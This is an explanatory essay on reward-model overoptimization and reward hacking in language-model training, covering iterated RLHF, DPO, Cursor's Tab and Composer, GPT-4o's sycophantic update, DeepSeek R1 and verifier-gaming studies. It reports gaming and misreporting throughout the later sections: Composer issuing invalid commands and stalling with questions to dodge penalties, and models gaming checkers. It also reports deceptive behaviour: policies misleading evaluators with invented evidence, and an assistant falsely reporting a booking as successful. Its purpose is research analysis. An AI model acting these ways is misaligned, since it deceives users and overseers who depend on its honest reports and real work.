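A reward model is hard to update continuously when people's judgments arrive in batches, so developers of language models repeat the reward-model loop in separate rounds. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi recount in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 because they had too few examples of high-scoring answers, which made their reward models unreliable on them. Bai's team restarted the policy from its supervised version in every round.

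Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds, and the reward model in each round is as good as the first one, then each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, with α at 1, β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, one round gives a gold reward of 1.8. Two rounds over the same distance give 3.0, three give 3.8 and four give 4.3. Each extra round adds less over a fixed distance, but under the formula a developer who took every round to its own peak would gain another 1.8 each time, without limit. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they did not test it.

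Wolf and colleagues did run several rounds, four in all, and repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds. In each round, a gold model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human judges and compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million.

Each round brought the proxy's scores closer to the gold scores and raised the best gold score. In the first round, the gold score fell below the starting policy's level once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, as long as the policy had started afresh. The second round improved results the most, and gains levelled off after the third for most versions. Every version still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth. The full spread of scores, not only the averages, showed that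 the proxy and the gold model still drifted apart at large KL divergences.

#### Old comparisons and new ones

The researchers trained the reward model on three different sets of comparisons: the latest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round, and all the comparisons from every round. Using all of them worked best, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest 1,000.

These results help to separate the effect of fresher judgments from the effect of more judgments. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first round's model, yet it prevented the collapse at large distances, so that improvement came from judging newer outputs. Pooling comparisons across rounds, up to 4,000 by the last, improved results further by adding more judgments. Old comparisons were therefore still useful, and direct human reward gives up the labelling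 saved by reusing them.

The results also depended on how the policy started each round, and were best when it returned to the supervised model every time. When the policy instead continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies led to steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. These findings support Gleave's proposal to discard whatever a policy learned from a faulty reward model. They also mean fresh judgments can repair a reward model more easily than they can repair a policy.

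These results don't establish three rounds as a general limit. The models are tiny by current standards, and all four rounds together used 4,000 comparisons, only twice the number that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do better than chance. A larger reward model with more data per round might keep improving for longer. The levelling off does contradict the idea that each round adds as much as the last, but it doesn't show whether the remaining error would ever disappear.

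### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but policies trained with it get worse in much the same way as those trained against one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The three methods use different loss functions on the same kind of comparisons. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the fixed set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates were used in place of a gold reward.

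With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The smallest model did worst and began to overoptimize almost at once. IPO resisted overoptimization better than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

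When the KL penalty was weak, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the comparisons. Training on the rest made them worse, even though those comparisons were new to them. The additional judgments did not help because they also concerned old summaries, and training on them pushed the policy further from anything people had judged.

Such a policy can put most of its probability on outputs that nobody has compared. In a simplified version of an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The starting model gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's preference between A and B has changed from the starting model's, so it is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% and a policy that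 gives each of them 1% and C the other 98% both minimize the loss, so the comparisons provide no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

The researchers also trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Someone comparing the policy's current outputs would see answer C immediately. The fixed set of judgments is therefore enough to cause the problem, even without a separate reward model.

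### Ensembles and early stopping

Developers who can't afford more judgments can instead train several reward models and give the policy their average or lowest score. The lowest score is the more cautious choice, since an output then needs a high score from every model to earn a high reward. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds in both ways. With small reward models, the average was not significantly better than the latest model alone. With larger ones, by the fourth round both combinations came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons.

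An ensemble takes more compute because every model has to score every rollout. As in active querying, it also doesn't help with errors that all its members share. If every member overrates long answers, even the lowest score will be too high.

Another option is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner, although they suspect that this depends on the training settings. Neither method raises the peak gold score. They only keep the policy from going past the peak, and the developer can't locate it from the proxy score, which keeps rising. For DPO-type methods, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy on held-out comparisons and the quality of the policy when they looked at models of a single size.

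Finding the peak therefore takes some fresh judgments, though far fewer than training does. If people compare 400 answers from each of ten checkpoints with the starting model's answers, they make 4,000 judgments, and each win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but not to tell neighbouring checkpoints apart.

### Too few judgments and wrong judgments

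More judgments correct only some of the errors in a learned reward. The total error for an output has two parts:

proxy score − deserved score = (proxy score − judges' average score) + (judges' average score − deserved score)

The first bracket is estimation error, which arises because the reward model was trained on too few judgments, or none on outputs of this kind. The second is judgment error, which would remain even if everybody in the pool of judges scored the output. Suppose a persuasive but false answer deserves 2 out of 10, judges would give it 6 on average, and the reward model predicts 9. With enough fresh judgments, the prediction will fall to 6 and stay there. Direct human reward would remove the estimation error at once, but the policy would still receive a reward of 6 for a false answer.

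Random mistakes by individual judges count as estimation error because they average out. Aouad and colleagues simulated them by drawing labels at random according to the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold reward still rose with √(log M), though less neatly. Their theory also predicts this pattern for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues had real people judge some of their agents, so their results show the effect of errors in human judgment. Agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the program's comparisons in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of the difference came from accidental labelling mistakes, which matter a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. But people also judged by standards other than the game's score. For instance, they marked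 down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the developer wants a high score or a character that stays alive.

People also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere. The agents learned to repeat those movements without getting anywhere. More comparisons by the same people would probably have reinforced this behavior, because each clip lasted only 1.7 seconds and the movement looked promising every time. A person who watched whole episodes might have noticed the repetition, whether or not a reward model was used.

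Most of the simulated experiments cannot detect errors in the judgments themselves. In the studies by Gao, Wolf and Aouad and their colleagues, the same gold model supplies the labels and grades the result, so its judgments are correct by definition. Ye and Benton's AI expert also did both. These studies measure how well extra judgments reduce estimation error, and their results would be just as encouraging if the gold model gave false answers high scores. The DPO experiments are a partial exception, since people made the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Some of the decline in those experiments may reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the original labellers.

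Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is judgment error. Their example is a simulated robot hand, from Christiano and colleagues, that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without holding it. Thousands more comparisons from the same camera angle would have trained the reward model to predict this mistaken judgment more accurately. A few comparisons using a second camera would probably have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

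## Systems trained where judgments are cheap or free

Some developers get judgments at almost no cost, because people accept or reject a product's outputs as they work, and programs can check answers to many maths and coding problems. Neither source replaces an expert, but systems trained on these judgments show what developers do when labels are no longer scarce. Some of these systems were trained without a reward model, and in several cases the policy still learned to earn reward for behaviour that nobody wanted.

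### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects many judgments without paying anyone to make them.

Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions. One option was to train a separate model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, and to hide the unpromising ones. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently did this in 2022 with a simple statistical model that looked at 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jain calls this approach viable, but Cursor chose to train the Tab model itself on the programmers' decisions. A simplified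 version of the reward is:

- +0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Tab therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise, Tab could receive 2.25 by splitting one edit into three accepted suggestions, instead of 0.75 for offering it whole.

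This is very close to direct human reward. The algorithm needs users' decisions about the current policy's suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version and collects responses before the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have made.

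Cursor used no separate predictor because it wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code. The price of labels doesn't explain the choice, since a separate predictor could have learned from the same free decisions. Jain presumes that Tab learned something like the acceptance probability internally, much as a DPO policy contains an implicit reward model. The alternative Cursor rejected was a filter applied after training, and Jain reports no test against a reward model that scored rollouts during training.

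### Loopholes in Composer's reward

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It first runs automatic tests to catch versions that have become worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

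Composer also found two loopholes. One arose because Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. If, for example, success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example incurs no penalty. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid commands as failures.

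The other loophole was that Composer could avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It learned to do this because part of the reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change while monitoring Composer and adjusted the reward.

Both problems came from the rules Cursor used to convert users' behaviour into numbers. They could have arisen even with users who judged well and a reward model that predicted human judgments accurately. Developers who drop the reward model still have to write such rules, unless the judges supply the numbers themselves. Any mistake in the rules adds to the estimation and judgment errors described in the previous section.

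Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make exploitation harder to hide. In a simulated environment, a policy that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempted exploit becomes a bug report. This is plausible for exploits that users would notice, such as an agent that stops editing code, but less reassuring for faults they don't notice, such as a security hole in an edit they keep.

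### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users also provide free judgments by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These clicks contributed to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and OpenAI rates them with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs data. OpenAI believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

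A small change in weights can reverse which answer earns more. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

These numbers are hypothetical. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its explanation is an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

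OpenAI does not say whether it trained a reward model on the clicks. It probably used some kind of predictor, because the model generates new responses during training that no user has clicked on. If so, OpenAI still needed a reward model even though the judgments were free. A more accurate predictor might not have helped, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback itself sometimes favours agreeable responses.

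A user's approval differs from an expert's judgment. Someone who wants to quit a job in anger may click thumbs-up on a reply that encourages them, while a careers adviser reading the same conversation would ask whether the advice was sound. The user has a stake in the answer and clicks before its consequences are known. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

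Before the launch, experienced OpenAI staff tried the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The experts did only somewhat better than the users. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and their testing never explicitly identified sycophancy.

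### Answers that a program can check

Flattery doesn't affect a program's judgments, and for some tasks a program can judge every rollout. The Chinese company DeepSeek used programs this way to train R1-Zero, an experimental model for maths, coding and logic described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A separate rule rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

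The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million judged outputs. Each step used 32 problems and the run made 1.6 passes through the data, so DeepSeek needed about 208,000 different problems. It used each problem's known answer or set of tests, rather than a reward model, to judge about 26 outputs.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a neural reward model on these tasks. It had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. The cost of human labels isn't among the reasons. Collecting fresh judgments as a remedy would also require retraining, since new labels would help only after developers had used them to update the reward model, and that takes computing even when the labels are free.

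DeepSeek did use reward models for R1, the version it intended for general use. For tasks that no program can check, it trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to limit bias towards long answers. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

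In one run, the helpfulness model's reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems, a failure DeepSeek had wanted to avoid. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

It is hard to explain this reward model as a way to save judgments. If the final stage kept the earlier batch size of 512, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 outputs, some of which were maths or code. V3 had already made 264,000 judgments on the pairs that DeepSeek kept. For a single run, V3 might have judged the policy's outputs directly with about the same number of judgments. A reward model could still have been useful for its speed or for repeated runs, but DeepSeek does not discuss using V3 directly.

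### When the checker is wrong

A checker can apply its test perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule explaining which ones travel east. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested only whether the answer labelled each train in the problem correctly, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

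The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, which makes a list of the old names fail but doesn't affect a rule about red cars. They found no lists from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had not been trained with automatic checkers. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been, produced them repeatedly. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 such answers on the ten easiest levels of the test and 458 on the ten hardest.

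These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model with the same procedure, one against the original checker and the other against a stricter checker that used renamed trains. The gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept growing with the original checker, but stayed near zero with the stricter one. The better rule therefore solved the problem without more human judgments. The evidence covers only one kind of puzzle, though, and the researchers knew which loophole to close.

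Some checkers are harder to repair. Tests can prove that a program is faulty, but passing them doesn't prove that it is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines how this affects a model that reviews code. The model can call a function buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm. It can also call the function correct, and it is rewarded for this whenever the tests find no fault. Suppose the tests miss a bug, and the model can find a failing input 30% of the time. Looking for the bug earns an average reward of 0.3, while calling the code correct always earns 1, so training can teach the model to call code correct instead of looking for bugs.

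Cursor has had similar problems with automatic tests. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, a news report on Composer 2.5, the company deleted features from existing programs and rewarded the model for restoring them, which it checked with the programs' own tests. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, and new kinds of reward hacking appeared as the model became more capable.

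### How training affected human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often human judges accept wrong answers after a policy has trained to please them, which none of the accounts above does. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

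The passage evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes per question. The program evaluators were ten students with experience in Python, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. The policies trained on three different rewards:

| Task | Reward in training | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
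|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Reward model fitted to untimed human judgments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages | Reward model fitted to public votes on chatbot answers | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 1 for passing the two simplest tests, otherwise 0 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, evaluators approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

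Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The trained policy gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

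In this experiment, people accepted more of the bad outputs, so the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses that human judges share with the training reward. If the policies had exploited only a reward model's prediction errors, people would have rejected those outputs. The simulated studies of overoptimization could not reveal these shared weaknesses.

It is still not a test of direct human reward, because no person judged the rollouts during training. Two of the rewards were learned predictors, one of them trained on judgments from members of the public. The reward for programs was a fixed rule that imitated the evaluators' habit of trying two or three simple tests. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, so direct reward from hurried evaluators might have had a similar effect.

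### Simulated users without a reward model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) removed the reward model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that had already gone through safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad. Language models played the users and gave the verdicts. After each round, the researchers collected new verdicts on the latest policy's conversations.

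Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage these habits in users who wanted encouragement.

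The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward bad advice. The descriptions of these users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers tested such a policy on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, its scores hardly differed from the original model's.

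More supervision helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Having another AI model veto harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the veto stopped the policy from falsely claiming success, but the policy then learned to talk users out of the trip.

This is good evidence that replacing the reward model with fresh judgments does not prevent exploitation when the judges are exploitable. We can infer little from it about how often the problem would occur with real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the setting in which users regularly enjoy the results of harmful choices is unrealistic. The experiment also included no one resembling a careful expert.

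### Would careful experts avoid these errors?

An expert with several hours would probably accept fewer bad programs than a student with ten minutes, and Wen and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They trained additional policies on what they call the oracle reward, which is given only for a correct answer about a passage or a program that passes every test. People prepared the answers and tests without time limits, with three to five people settling the answer to each question. Each programming problem had about 34 tests on average. The resulting policies became more accurate, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards.

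So a policy trained on an accurate reward misleads people less. But the people who set the standards did so before any policy had generated arguments for a wrong answer, which is easier than resisting a persuasive argument. The experiment doesn't show whether experts would stay accurate if a policy were trained for months on their approval. On the passage task, the oracle reward also did little to improve the explanations, because it scored only the final answer. Evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

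The first row of the table suggests that giving judges unlimited time is not enough. The reward model in that row was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, yet evaluators' errors rose by 15.6 points, about twice as much as with the reward model trained on public votes. But those people judged arguments written by humans and GPT-4, so the reward model may have misjudged the policy's newer arguments. Untimed judgments of the newer arguments might have prevented some of the increase in errors.

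Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits. They also did not compare evaluators of different ability, which they name as a limitation. Settling the question would require an experiment in which experts judge each rollout during training, with different groups taking ten minutes, an hour or a day. The case for Shlegeris's proposal to spend more labour on each judgment depends on the result.

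Experts have one advantage over users that doesn't depend on time. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, though it can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. Access to evidence also matters, as it did for the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. An expert with the full record could find the hidden booking error in seconds.

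### Which systems could have waited for an expert

Tab's two-hour training cycle leaves enough time for an expert to judge a suggestion, but there are too many suggestions for experts to judge them all. Spending ten seconds on each of 400 million daily requests would occupy about 139,000 people working eight-hour days. Cursor could have experts judge a sample, but they would often be worse judges than the user, who knows best whether a suggestion matches what they were about to do.

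Composer's training could accommodate slower feedback. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to return only every few hours as agents take on longer tasks, which would leave time for careful review. However, the reward is noisy, so training needs large batches. If a batch contained 10,000 sessions and each review took half an hour, Cursor would need 1,000 reviewers to finish within one five-hour cycle. Experts might give less noisy verdicts, in which case smaller batches could be enough.

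OpenAI had no comparable need for speed. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and could have delayed the April update while experts investigated why the model felt wrong. They would have had to judge one finished model thoroughly rather than judge every rollout.

DeepSeek could not realistically have used experts to judge R1-Zero's outputs during training. It generated the outputs in batches of 8,192, so training would have paused for judgments about 650 times. If each pause lasted half an hour, the pauses would have added only 325 hours to a 198-hour run. But keeping them that short would have required 8,192 experts working at once and 2.7 million hours of their time in total, which is more than 1,300 working years.

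With the same batch sizes, the last 400 steps of R1's training involved only 25 batches. If ordinary labellers took five minutes over each output, 100 of them could judge a batch in about seven hours, and the whole stage in five working weeks. At $20 an hour this would cost about $340,000, slightly more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek estimates for all the computing behind R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek could probably have afforded direct human reward for a single run of this stage. It used a reward model instead, and cut the stage short because the policy could exploit the model.
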